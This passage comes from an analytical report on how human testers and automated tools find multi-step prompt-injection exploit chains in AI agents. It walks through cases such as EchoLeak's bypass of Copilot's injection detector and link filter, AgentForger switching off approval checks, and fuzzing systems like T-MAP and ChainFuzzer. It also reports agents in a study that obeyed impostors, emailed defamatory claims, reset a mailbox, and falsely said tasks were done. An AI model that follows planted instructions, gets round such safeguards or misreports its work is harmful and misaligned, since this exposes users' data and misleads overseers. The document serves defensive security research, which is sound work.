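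In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) give the larger example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. It has 10²⁰ configurations and 48,450,000 combinations of four input values. They estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every four-way combination, which is feasible if software generates the tests.

The approach works only if failures involve few factors, and Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence that they do. They examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure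 needed more than six. NIST now states in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, but that testing these combinations cannot guarantee finding every defect.

These figures may be biased. The medical study began with 342 recalls, but 233 lacked enough information to count the conditions. Failures with many conditions are harder to diagnose, so they may be overrepresented among those 233.

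The finding also holds for some single flaws used in deliberate attacks. In NIST's *Combinatorial Methods in Cybersecurity Testing*, a review of more than 3,000 reports found that one parameter appeared to cause over 90% of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Two or three parameters together caused the rest. NIST also attributes about two-thirds of security vulnerabilities to ordinary coding errors, the kind of fault the original studies covered. In March 2025, it was still an open question whether results about ordinary bugs extend to vulnerabilities in software with many optional features, which Bächle (2025) asked in *T-Wise Interaction Sampling for Vulnerability Discovery in Configurable Systems*.

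None of this limits the length of an exploit chain. A chain of five flaws, each with two conditions, may need ten conditions in total. A failure that needs eight unusual conditions hardly ever happens by chance, so it seldom enters a bug database, but an attacker can arrange the conditions one at a time. The six-factor finding is a reasonable guide for testing one tool, or the transfer of data from one tool to another, but not a good reason to stop looking at chains of more than six steps. Li and colleagues' test cases, which contain two to six calls, don't support such a limit either, because the researchers built the chains themselves.

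Kuhn and colleagues caution that their approach may be less effective when failures depend on the order of events. Sequence covering arrays are a later adaptation for such failures. Colbourn's *Linear Extensions and Sequence Covering Arrays* describes a set of tests in which each test performs every event in some order, and all *t*! possible orders of any *t* events appear in at least one test each. Ratliff's *Black-box Testing Mobile Applications Using Sequence Covering Arrays* applies the idea to phone apps and does not require the chosen events to be consecutive.

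The assistant's twelve tools form 220 × 6 = 1,320 ordered sequences of three different tools. One run through all twelve covers 220 of these sequences, so covering them all takes at least six runs, and a practical set would again be larger. That is far fewer than 1,320 separate tests, but this array could miss the lost document because the chain uses deletion twice, first on the original and then on the archive, and each event appears only once in a run. The tester would have to enter the two deletions as separate events, and to do that they would already have to suspect that the difference matters. Other calls in the same run could also interfere, for example by saving another copy of the document between the two deletions.

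### When a step works only some of the time

In basic attack graphs and covering arrays, a step either works or doesn't, but a language model follows an instruction only with some probability. If each of three independent steps works 80% of the time, the whole chain works about 51% of the time (0.8³). A tester who tries the chain once has a 49% chance of missing it, while an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

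Longer chains are easier to miss. A chain of five steps that each work half the time succeeds in about 3% of attempts, and a tester would need 95 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A few failed trials therefore don't justify deleting a path from the map.

Steps in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. If testers measured each 80% rate separately, the rate for the whole chain could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how often the failures coincide. The conversation history also matters, since Li and colleagues' agents readily finished chains that appeared to be under way. A better method is to measure each step in the state left by the previous steps. The product of those rates is the chain's success rate, whether or not the steps are independent.

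Attack graphs can include probabilities. In the paper that Longstaff and Wing reprint, Sheyner and colleagues assigned a chance of detection to each step in a slightly modified version of their smaller network, then computed the intruder's best route. The intruder had a 0.2 probability of taking over the database server unnoticed. Adding a monitor on the traffic between the two servers would reduce this to 0.025, while adding one on the database server itself would reduce it only to 0.16. The researchers chose the detection rates arbitrarily, but the calculation shows how an attack graph can help a defender choose between two protections.

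Reliable success rates are harder to obtain for an agent because they change with the wording of the attack, the version of the model and the rest of the conversation. An attacker can also keep rewording an instruction until it works, so the rate for one wording is at best a lower limit on a persistent attacker's success rate.

A designer can avoid relying on such estimates by assuming that the model will always obey planted text, then working out which harms the assistant's permissions would still prevent. The resulting map is pessimistic because it includes many paths that would usually fail. But if a harm is unreachable on the map, an attacker can't make it reachable by wording the planted text better.

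### Design rules that exclude classes of chains

Several design rules for agents take this pessimistic view. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Whoever wrote the untrusted content may be able to make the agent send out the private data. All 24 paths in the client's document example need all three, so removing any one of them blocks the whole class of paths, while removing a single tool blocks far fewer.

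| Restriction | Paths left out of 24 | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mail-sending tool | 18 | All outgoing mail |
| Remove the command line | 9 | Scripts and bulk file operations |
| Keep all outside text away from the assistant | 0 | Help with clients' emails, invitations and web pages |
| Deny access to client documents | 0 | All work on those documents |
| Block every route to outside recipients | 0 | Sending work to clients, and most web browsing |

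The zeros depend on covering every route. If a designer relied on the nine-leaf tree, they might try to block access to client documents by removing the two tools that open them, file reading and the command line, but the sharing tool could still pass on a document unopened. A program that computed the smallest set of tools to remove from that tree would make the same mistake, because the tree omits the sharing route. As with the protection against deletion, the restriction belongs in the storage system itself.

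Blocking outside recipients would probably be the most attractive of the three complete restrictions for an assistant that mainly does internal work, but many harmful chains would still be possible. Planted text could still lead the assistant to change the figures in a contract or send a confidential file to the whole company. It could also reach a colleague's assistant that is allowed to write to clients, which would reopen a route outside the company. The document could also still be lost, because that chain involves no outside communication. Every instruction in it comes from the employee's own account, and preventing the loss still requires the recoverable storage described earlier.

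Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, covers more kinds of harm. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent should have no more than two in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Because the rule counts changes as well as messages, it would require supervision for an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can edit confidential contracts. It would not require supervision in the case of the lost document if the designer treats requests from the employee's account as trustworthy, since the assistant would then have only two of the properties.

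A rule that applies to one session at a time may not be enough when the assistant keeps long-term notes. On Monday the assistant reads a web page and saves some of its text, without access to client documents. On Friday it opens client documents and sends mail, with no outside material except the saved note. Each session appears to have only two of the properties, but the chain across both days has all three. To close this gap, the designer has to treat Monday's notes as untrusted input whenever the assistant reads them again.

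Tracing data flows between tools can reveal multi-step attack paths before release. The designer marks each tool as a source of untrusted text, a source of private data or a way to send data out of the system, and some tools get more than one mark. The designer then follows each tool's output to every place that might later use it, including stored notes and other agents. Because an ordinary agent combines all its data into a single input, any source can influence any later tool call. The analysis will therefore find a dangerous flow in almost every useful combination of tools, unless the designer separates the data.

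*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) collects methods of separation. In one, the agent fixes its list of calls before reading any outside data. Asked to summarise the day's mail for the employee's manager, the office assistant would commit to reading the mail, writing a summary and sending it to the manager. Text planted in an email could distort the summary but could not add a call that shares a file. Another method divides the work between a planning model, which calls the tools but never receives outside text, and a reading model, which processes that text but has no tools. Ordinary code inserts the reading model's output where the plan needs it, without passing it to the planning model.

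These designs are least useful for tasks in which the next step depends on the content of a message. If the employee asks the assistant to deal with whatever a client needs, nobody can list the tool calls in advance. The designer then has to involve the employee in each decision or let the client's text influence which tools the assistant uses. The distorted summary also remains a danger, because the manager may read in it that a payment is due today and pay. That last step of the chain is a human action, which no restriction on the assistant's tools can block.

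## How human testers build exploit chains

Analysts can draw an attack graph only after somebody has described the individual steps. Human testers usually start without that description, so they build a chain from both ends. They choose a harm and work out what it requires, and meanwhile they explore the system and note everything it lets them do. The chain is complete when the actions they have found meet all the harm's requirements.

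### Going back to the useless findings

Suppose the office assistant's owner has restricted file sharing to people in the address book. A tester tries to send a client's document to a stranger with the sharing tool, fails, and decides the tool can't be exploited. Later the tester notices that the assistant adds the organiser of every meeting it accepts to the address book, which is only a small nuisance on its own. Combined with the sharing rule, this lets a stranger become eligible to receive files by sending a meeting invitation that the assistant accepts.

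The tester may be more likely to make the connection if they recorded why the first attempt failed. If they noted that sharing is safe as long as strangers can't get into the address book, they can try to get a stranger into it next, whereas a note that sharing is safe gives them no reason to come back to it.

Interviews with professionals suggest that red teams work this way. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve people who attack clients' systems for a living, mostly in Central Europe, for an average of 55 minutes each. Participants needed at least four years in IT security, and three worked mainly in red teaming. The researchers kept recruiting until further interviews produced no new themes, then coded the transcripts separately and compared the results. They report that a red team keeps a map of what it knows or has already broken into, and compares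 it with an imagined map of the company that includes the final objective. When the two maps converge, the team should be able to reach the objective.

Testers explore mostly by looking for surprises. They form an expectation of how the system should behave, send it something unusual, and investigate if the response doesn't match it. They decide where to look largely from experience. One participant said, "I search for vulnerabilities that I have seen and exploited before." Others focus on functions that developers often get wrong, such as file uploads, or remember the habits of a client they have tested before.

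These testers' descriptions of their own work may be tidier than the work itself. Happe and Cito didn't watch anyone test a system or measure what the testers found, and their interviews covered networks, websites and industrial equipment, not AI agents. Other research on testers often addresses different questions. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) examined how people who hunt bugs for rewards choose between programmes and what they like or dislike about them, but not how they search for bugs. Happe and Cito also point to a study that matched records of attacks to a catalogue of techniques, which shows what the attackers did but not why they chose to do it.

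### The chain in ChatGPT Agent

In CAISI's July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, the testers returned to something they had dismissed. The team had specialists in both computer security and AI agent security. According to OpenAI, early access helped them understand the system's architecture, and they later attacked the released product.

The team found two new vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged in to. The team first concluded that the flaws were useless to an attacker, because the product's built-in security measures seemed to prevent such attacks.

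On further analysis, the team found that it could get past those measures by adding an agent hijacking attack. The combined attack also bypassed several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The first judgement was wrong even though the team had the right expertise and had studied the architecture. This could have happened because a specialist in ordinary software may correctly find that a protection blocks a flaw, while a specialist in language models may know how to make an agent act for an attacker. Neither finding is a complete attack, and somebody has to ask whether controlling the agent would get past the protection. OpenAI doesn't describe the conversation that led to the answer, but it credits the mix of disciplines. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI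 Innovation* also describes a team with expertise in both machine learning and cybersecurity.

The team also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the vulnerabilities. OpenAI doesn't say what the agent contributed, so the case is weaker evidence about what people can do unaided. The agent might have done routine work that any tester could have done more slowly, or it might have suggested something the team had overlooked.

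The experts found this chain, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they predicted it before testing, and at one point they believed the opposite. The account also omits how many hours the team worked, how long it took to change its mind, and how many attempts the 50% figure is based on. Without those details, it's unclear whether a typical engagement would have ended before that point.

The fix took a day, which is reassuring about this chain but less so about similar ones. It probably closed particular flaws and left the agent generally susceptible to hijacking, since contestants in CAISI's public competition hijacked all 13 models they attacked. Another software flaw that looks unexploitable today could become useful to attackers in the same way.

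### EchoLeak

In EchoLeak, an exploit chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot, testers improved an attack one condition at a time. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mail, files and chats. An outsider couldn't use Copilot directly, but could send an employee an email that Copilot might later retrieve. Instructions in the email could make Copilot put confidential information into its answer in a form that also sent the information to the attacker.

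Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how his team at Aim Labs, a security research group, built the chain. The team's instructions got past Microsoft's injection detector because they read like a request to the human recipient. To send the data out, the team first considered a link in Copilot's answer, but a filter removed links to outside sites. The team then found a kind of link that the filter missed. This attack worked, but only if the employee clicked the link.

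To remove the need for a click, the team looked for content that the browser would load automatically. A security rule let the page load content only from approved sites, so they searched those sites for a service that would pass a request on to the attacker. The first service they found worked only if the employee accepted an invitation from the attacker, but the second did not require this. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, which is a normal use of Copilot. The team made this retrieval more likely by making the email seem relevant to many workplace topics.

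Ravia's team combined reasoning backwards from the harm with a fairly tedious search. They knew they needed an outgoing channel before they knew which one, and they used each partial success to work out which condition to remove next. A tester who stopped at the first version could have reported a serious flaw without discovering how much worse it could get.

Aim Labs built the first working version of the EchoLeak exploit chain in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which deployed a complete fix in May, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). There was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Judging the severity of a complete chain also takes judgement, and experts' scores differed even after publication. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, which counts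 as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

EchoLeak was foreseeable in outline. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier exploit chain in Copilot that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot fetch sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user then had to click. In a post about Ravia's article, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Anyone who knew those cases could have predicted in 2024 that attackers would again try to use planted text to send private data out through Copilot's answers.

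Predicting which approved service would carry the data was much harder, and Aim Labs found it only by searching. Microsoft's engineers seem to have anticipated the general danger, since they had built an injection detector, a link filter and a list of approved sites. The chain bypassed all three. Anticipating this class of attack was useful, but it didn't protect Copilot's users while one outgoing route remained open.

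### AgentForger

The AgentForger exploit combined two convenient features of the tool that lets ChatGPT's business customers build agents by describing them. Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security firm Zenity, found it. A link to the tool could contain a description of an agent, and the tool began building that agent as soon as the page opened, without waiting for the user to confirm. The description could also change the agent's security settings, including whether it needed a person's approval before sending mail.

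An employee who clicked an attacker's link could therefore create an agent with its approvals switched off. The agent could use any mail, chat or file service the employee had already connected to ChatGPT. It ran on a schedule, so the attacker could keep sending it instructions by email. Zenity Labs says the possible consequences include impersonating the employee, collecting passwords and phishing colleagues. The attack required an employee who was logged in, had access to the agent builder, had connected at least one service and clicked the link, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*.

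Neither feature would have been as harmful without the other. The employee would have had a chance to read the description if the tool had waited for confirmation. If the description had been unable to turn off approvals, the new agent would still have had to ask before sending anything. A designer could have caught the problem by asking whether an instruction can switch off the check meant to apply to it.

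The attack uses cross-site request forgery, an old, well-known web security problem in which a link or web page makes someone's browser send a command they never intended. Zenity Labs applied it to a tool that could create a whole agent from a single command. It reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. Zenity says there is no evidence that attackers used it.

### Two weeks with live agents

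Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, show in more detail how people explore without a fixed plan. They invited 20 AI researchers to attack six agents over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Four used the model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a memory that lasted between sessions, a command line and access to the chat platform Discord. The agents also managed email accounts, and they could use their tools without restriction and rewrite their own instructions.

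The team describes eleven cases and five failed attempts. Some successes needed little more than a change of wording. One agent refused to reveal a social security number from an email, but forwarded the whole email when asked, including the number, bank details and medical information. In another case, which involved no attack, the company behind Kimi cut off answers to ordinary questions about politically sensitive subjects.

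Impersonating an agent's owner took more persistence, and several researchers failed before one succeeded. In an existing conversation, the agent wasn't fooled by a display name changed to match the owner's, because it checked the account's permanent identifier. The same trick worked in a new private channel, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicions. The impostor then got the agent to delete its memory and instruction files and reassign administrative access.

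That success became part of another chain. During a failed attack, testers had noticed that agents shared information about suspicious people with each other without being told to. After the two weeks ended, a researcher combined this observation with the impersonation. Posing as the owner, the researcher told an agent about an invented emergency and a supposedly dangerous person, and the agent emailed the defamatory claims to its contacts.

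In the most elaborate case, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added special days on which agents should behave in unusual ways. When reminded of the constitution, the agent tried to make other agents shut down. It also removed people from the server after the researcher added them to a list of banned members, and it shared the link with another agent unprompted. Writing rules together, saving a link and editing a shared document are all ordinary, so a test of any one of them alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

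Some harms were not ones the testers had in mind. In one case, a researcher tested whether an agent would keep a secret from its owner, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting its entire mail setup and did so once the researcher agreed. The owner lost the use of the agent's email, but the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that this failure arose by a different route from the one they set out to test.

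The agents also resisted many attacks. One rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and images, as well as more than 14 attempts to claim special authority with fake system tags. Others refused to help forge an email or hand over their configuration files.

The study can't show how often such attacks would succeed. Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that the weaknesses existed, so they didn't estimate failure rates, and they didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. The software was at an early stage, and its scheduled tasks often failed to run. Its broad permissions also made serious damage easier than it would be in a carefully restricted product. The testers were AI researchers, who may think of different attacks than a criminal or a bored employee would.

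### What people bring to the search

People can recognise a harm that nobody has written down. A tester who has worked in accounts knows that changing the bank details on one invoice may cost a company more than deleting a hundred files, even though the office assistant would use the same file-writing tool for harmless edits. The red teamers Happe and Cito describe study how a company works once they are inside, then design attacks that resemble its normal activity. A list of tools and permissions contains little of this knowledge.

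Human testers also reuse ideas from one system to attack another. AgentForger adapted a familiar web attack, and EchoLeak extended attacks on other assistants. ShadowLeak, described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, used a similar idea against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Hidden text in an email made the tool search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker's site. The data left from the service's own servers, where the victim's company might not see it, and the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. In August 2025, Zenity Labs (2025) presented exploit chains against products from several companies. According to The Jerusalem Post, the results included leaked customer databases in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and redirected customer messages in Salesforce's Einstein.

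Skilled testers can develop new attacks when a target resists old ones. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted hijacking attacks that had worked on its predecessor, but NIST reports that the success rate rose sharply when red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks for it. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the increase wasn't just due to fitting the attacks to the test.

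### What limits them

Testers do not have time to try every sequence of calls, so they must choose which to test. Happe and Cito's participants described penetration tests of five to ten days by one or two people, and red-team operations of 30 days or more by three or four. At one trial a minute, two people working eight-hour days for ten days could try only about 4% of the office assistant's five-call sequences. Testers also lose concentration, and one said that motivation drops after three or four days on a monotonous web application.

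Experience helps testers choose where to look, but it can also narrow their search. Happe and Cito warn that testers may find vulnerabilities where they habitually look and miss many elsewhere. Each discovery draws more attention to the same area, which leads to more discoveries there and reinforces the habit. The type of job has a similar effect. One participant said that nobody looks for previously unknown software flaws when the assignment is to check a company network's configuration. This is sensible when time is limited, but an exploit chain may need both an unknown software flaw and a configuration error.

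Specialisation can also limit which exploit chains a tester finds. Happe and Cito's participants recommended a broad base with one or two specialities, and drew on their colleagues' experience as well as their own. A tester who knows language models but not web security would have had trouble inventing AgentForger, however long they spent on it. Specialists who join a red-team operation late can't easily fill such gaps, because they lack the rest of the team's knowledge of the target.

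Keeping track of a system's state is especially difficult with agents. Happe and Cito's participants found it tedious to test APIs, where each call may depend on the results of earlier ones and the documentation usually describes calls separately. Testing an agent's tools is similar, but the tester must also track the conversation and the agent's memory. A tester is unlikely to keep more than a few of the possible states in mind.

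Agents can also mislead testers by reporting that they have completed a task when they haven't. This happened in several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, including the one where the secret remained in the mailbox. A tester who relied on the agent's report would have recorded the wrong starting point for the next step. Checking the files, mailbox and permissions directly after each step takes longer, but it prevents one false report from causing errors in the rest of the chain.

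### The problem of published successes

Nearly all the chains described here are known because someone made them work, and security companies have good reasons to publicise their successes. Aim Labs and Zenity both offer protection against the type of attack they reported. Testers rarely write about engagements in which they found nothing, and companies may not disclose chains they haven't fixed. The published cases therefore don't show what share of engagements uncover a multi-step exploit, or what share of existing exploits people find.

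CAISI's team built a full exploit chain against ChatGPT Agent. FAR.AI's testing of the same product found only three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. The two teams may have had different goals, access and amounts of time, so these results don't show that CAISI's testers were better. But CAISI's result alone would give too favourable an impression of how readily experts find such chains.

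Selection matters less for the narrower claim that people can find chains made of apparently harmless parts, because CAISI's chain is enough to establish it. The accounts of how people found the chains are less reliable, because writers who know the outcome tend to leave out ideas that led nowhere. Ravia describes several obstacles, but all of them arose in steps that led to the final attack.

Red teams could keep a better record by registering each engagement before it starts, with its target, access, staff and hours, and publishing the result even if they find nothing. They could also date every finding they dismiss and note the protection that led them to dismiss it. Researchers could then count how many dismissed findings later became part of a chain, how long that took, and how many engagements ended before that happened.

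## How automated search looks for exploit chains

Software can easily log every attempt, including the failures, which human testers rarely do. Automated search uses that log to choose its next attack. Its success with exploit chains depends largely on how much information a failed attempt provides.

### The search loop

Suppose the software is looking for a way to make the office assistant send a client's document to a stranger. It proposes an attack, such as an email containing planted text. It tests the attack by putting the email in the inbox of a copy of the assistant and giving the assistant an ordinary task. A judge then scores the run on whether the document reached the stranger or, if it didn't, how far the attack got. The software uses the most promising attempts to update its attacks and repeats the process until its budget runs out.

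Scoring partial progress greatly reduces the number of tries needed to find a long chain. Suppose a chain has five steps, and the software has a 0.1 chance of guessing each one correctly. If the only feedback is whether the whole chain worked, each try succeeds with probability 0.1⁵, so the software needs 100,000 tries on average. If it gets feedback after every step, it can keep each correct guess and move on, so each step takes ten tries on average and the whole chain takes 50.

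If a chain has *k* steps and each guess at a step is right with probability *p*, blind search needs 1/*p*ᵏ tries and step-by-step search needs *k*/*p*. For ten steps with *p* = 1/10, that is ten billion tries compared with 100. Even one intermediate signal helps a great deal. With the same *p*, blind search for a five-step chain needs about 100,000 tries. If the software gets a signal when the first two steps are right, it needs about 100 tries for those two and 1,000 for the other three, or 1,100 in total.

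The calculation assumes that the signal is accurate and that a correct step works every time. Real agents are less reliable. If the software can't save the system's state after a successful step, it has to replay the earlier steps on every try, and any of them may fail.

Search methods differ mainly in how they use the scores. Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model to produce more attacks like those that scored well. Evolutionary search usually leaves the model unchanged and keeps a collection of attacks, which it alters to produce new ones. If it keeps only the highest scorers, the collection can fill up with versions of one trick, so some systems keep the best attack of each kind.

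Tree search treats each attack as a branching point and its variants as branches. Monte Carlo tree search, a common version, divides its attempts between branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely tried. *AgentVigil* (2025), by Wang, Siu and colleagues, uses this method to choose which prompt injections to develop further, without access to the agent's internals. The researchers say sparse feedback is one of the main difficulties.

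Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing. A fuzzer sends a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. A directed fuzzer also examines the program's code and favours inputs that get closer to a chosen dangerous operation.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

In OpenAI's Atlas browser, an agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes an automated attacker that targets this agent. The attacker is a frontier language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to write prompt injections.

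The attacking model tests candidate injections while it is still reasoning about an attack. It sends a candidate to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if the agent had come across the text during a task, and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the trace to revise the injection and runs the simulation again, repeating this several times before committing to a final attack. During training, rewards for successful attacks make the model better at the whole process.

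The trace is useful because the reward gives little information. If the goal is a bank transfer that takes forty steps, a failed attack gets no reward whether the agent ignored the injection or stopped at the last confirmation page. The trace shows which happened. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's reasoning, so an outside attacker would have less to learn from, which OpenAI considers an advantage for its own attacker.

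In OpenAI's demonstration, an attacker places a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and treats the planted text as an instruction. It sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI says the attacker can steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated red teaming produced a particular string of text or a single unintended tool call. It also says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. It published no counts for either claim, no baseline and no computing budget.

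Without counts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the long workflows were typical. The comparison with human testers is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how long they worked and whether they too could read the agent's reasoning. A longer campaign might have found a strategy that a short one missed.

The number of steps in an exploit is also a poor measure of how hard it was to find. Sending one email in a browser can take several clicks and keystrokes, and a single successful injection could start a long workflow in which the agent works out the remaining steps itself. EchoLeak needed far fewer actions, but its discoverers had to find a way past three separate protections.

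The attacker was still useful to OpenAI. It found a new class of attacks, and OpenAI responded with a security update, training a new version of the agent to resist them and strengthening the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI then gave the new version to all Atlas users.

### Searching through sequences of tool calls

*T-MAP*, released in March 2026 by researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and elsewhere, searches for single prompts that lead an agent through a harmful series of tool calls. It keeps an archive with 64 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of harm (such as data leaks) and eight styles of attack (such as role-play). Each cell holds the best prompt found so far and a record of what the agent did.

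In each round, the software chooses a successful prompt from one cell and tries to adapt it to a second cell. A language model compares the two cells' records to work out why one attack succeeded and the other failed. It also uses a graph that shows how often each move from one tool to the next has worked, and why. The graph is like an attack graph, but the software fills it in from its own trials. The software then runs the new prompt, updates the graph, and keeps the prompt if it works better than the one already in the second cell.

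The judge sorts runs into four levels: the agent refused, its tool calls produced errors, it did part of the harm, or it did all of it. The search can therefore reward an attack that gets past a refusal even if the tools then fail.

The researchers tested T-MAP on an agent running GPT-5-mini with five sets of tools: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a browser and a file system. They allowed 300 prompts for each set. By the end, T-MAP had a fully successful attack in an average of 57.8% of the 64 cells, or about 37, compared with 32.5% for an evolutionary search that did not analyse the agent's runs. Prompts written without any search succeeded in 1.9% of cells.

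T-MAP found about 22 different successful tool sequences for each set of tools, so some of its 37 successful cells must have shared a sequence. The simpler evolutionary search found 13. When the researchers connected two or three sets of tools at once, most methods succeeded less often, but 46% of T-MAP's distinct sequences crossed from one set to another, compared with 14% to 23% for the other methods. A tester looking for exploit chains can't find those sequences by examining each set separately.

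T-MAP's prompts come from the user and are meant to get a harmful task past the agent's refusals. They don't have to make every step look harmless, which is a requirement in STAC, the system Li and colleagues used to build the lost-document case.

In STAC, a language model first plans two to six tool calls, only the last of which reveals any harm. A second model runs the calls one by one in the test environment and repairs any that fail, so the search gets feedback after each step. A third model then works backwards, writing innocent-sounding requests that would lead to the early calls. These requests go into the conversation history, and a fourth model continues the conversation to try to get the agent under test to make the last call, while a judge scores each turn.

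Adapting to the agent's replies raised the average success rate from 80.0% on the first turn to 91.2% on the third. The prepared history also mattered. In a comparison on 390 cases, the full method succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single request for the final action succeeded 72.8% of the time. STAC shows that software can build valid chains of harmless-looking calls, but many of its successes didn't depend on leading the agent through one, since the harmful last step usually went through without the earlier conversation.

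Li and colleagues also tried their method on a live file system and browser, where the attacking software was given only descriptions of the tools and had to discover the rest. On 32 matched tasks, it succeeded 35.5% of the time with chains it had planned and checked in advance, and 12.5% when it improvised. Checking the chains still helped, but the success rate was far lower than in simulation.

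### Fuzzing the code around the model

An agent can also be vulnerable because its ordinary code uses the model's output without checking it enough. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentFuzz to find places where a user's text can reach a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database.

AgentFuzz first lists the dangerous operations in an agent's code and traces the functions that lead to them. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes a request that should make the agent use them. If the path runs through a calculator tool, for example, the request asks for a calculation. AgentFuzz runs the request, records which functions the agent used, and gives the request a score:

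*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5/*x* − (0.2*a* + 0.1*b*)

*S* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the intended ones. The distance *x* measures how far the run remained from the dangerous operation in the code. The penalty counts how often AgentFuzz has already chosen this request (*a*) and this path (*b*), so that it doesn't use its whole budget on a request that is close to the operation but has stopped getting closer.

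AgentFuzz can then reword the highest-scoring request so that the agent picks a different tool, or calculate a value that would pass the code's checks and insert it into the request. Each new request goes back through the same process.

Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, which together contained 828 dangerous operations, with a five-minute limit for each operation. It found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. An earlier tool, which relied mainly on analyzing the code, reported 342 vulnerabilities, but only ten were real. AgentFuzz avoided false alarms by checking whether its test input reached a dangerous operation while the agent was running.

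The researchers also reviewed 83 operations where AgentFuzz had reported nothing, and found one real vulnerability. The agent stored an attacker's text during one exchange and passed it to a dangerous operation in the next. One miss in 83 is a good result, but the missed vulnerability required a delayed, multi-step exploit, like the one through the office assistant's notes.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searches specifically for vulnerabilities that involve several tools. It starts from a dangerous operation and works backwards to find tools whose output could reach it, either directly or through stored data, such as a file. A language model removes chains that make no sense as a task. ChainFuzzer then writes a prompt for each remaining chain, compares the agent's actions with the intended ones, and repairs the prompt at the point where they diverge.

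In a sample of 200 chains, the first prompts took the agent through the intended chain in 27% of runs, and the repaired prompts in 95%. Across 20 agents, ChainFuzzer reported 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed them.

The total needs some caution. In 225 of the 365 cases, the attacker was the agent's own user, which matters for a shared online service but much less for someone running an agent on their own computer. Wu and colleagues don't report that the agents' developers confirmed any of the cases. For command execution, their test counted a success whenever the attacker's text reached the operation, even if it had no visible effect. ChainFuzzer and AgentFuzz were evaluated with different underlying models, agents and tests for success, so the larger total doesn't show that ChainFuzzer is ten times better.

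AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and T-MAP all report experiments that removed parts of the system to measure what each part contributed. The table shows the results of removing different kinds of feedback.

| System | Feedback removed | Result with it | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | Scores for choosing the next request | 34 vulnerabilities | 26 vulnerabilities |
| ChainFuzzer | Repairing prompts after failed runs | 365 vulnerabilities | 96 vulnerabilities |
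| T-MAP | Graph of moves between tools | 58.4% of cells | 45.7% of cells |
| T-MAP | Diagnosis of earlier successes and failures | 58.4% of cells | 49.8% of cells |

Feedback helped in every case. The reductions are much smaller than the 2,000-fold difference in the five-step example, partly because each reduced system still had some feedback. ChainFuzzer lost nearly three-quarters of its findings, probably because a prompt that fails at any step never reaches the dangerous operation.

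### Where the search goes wrong

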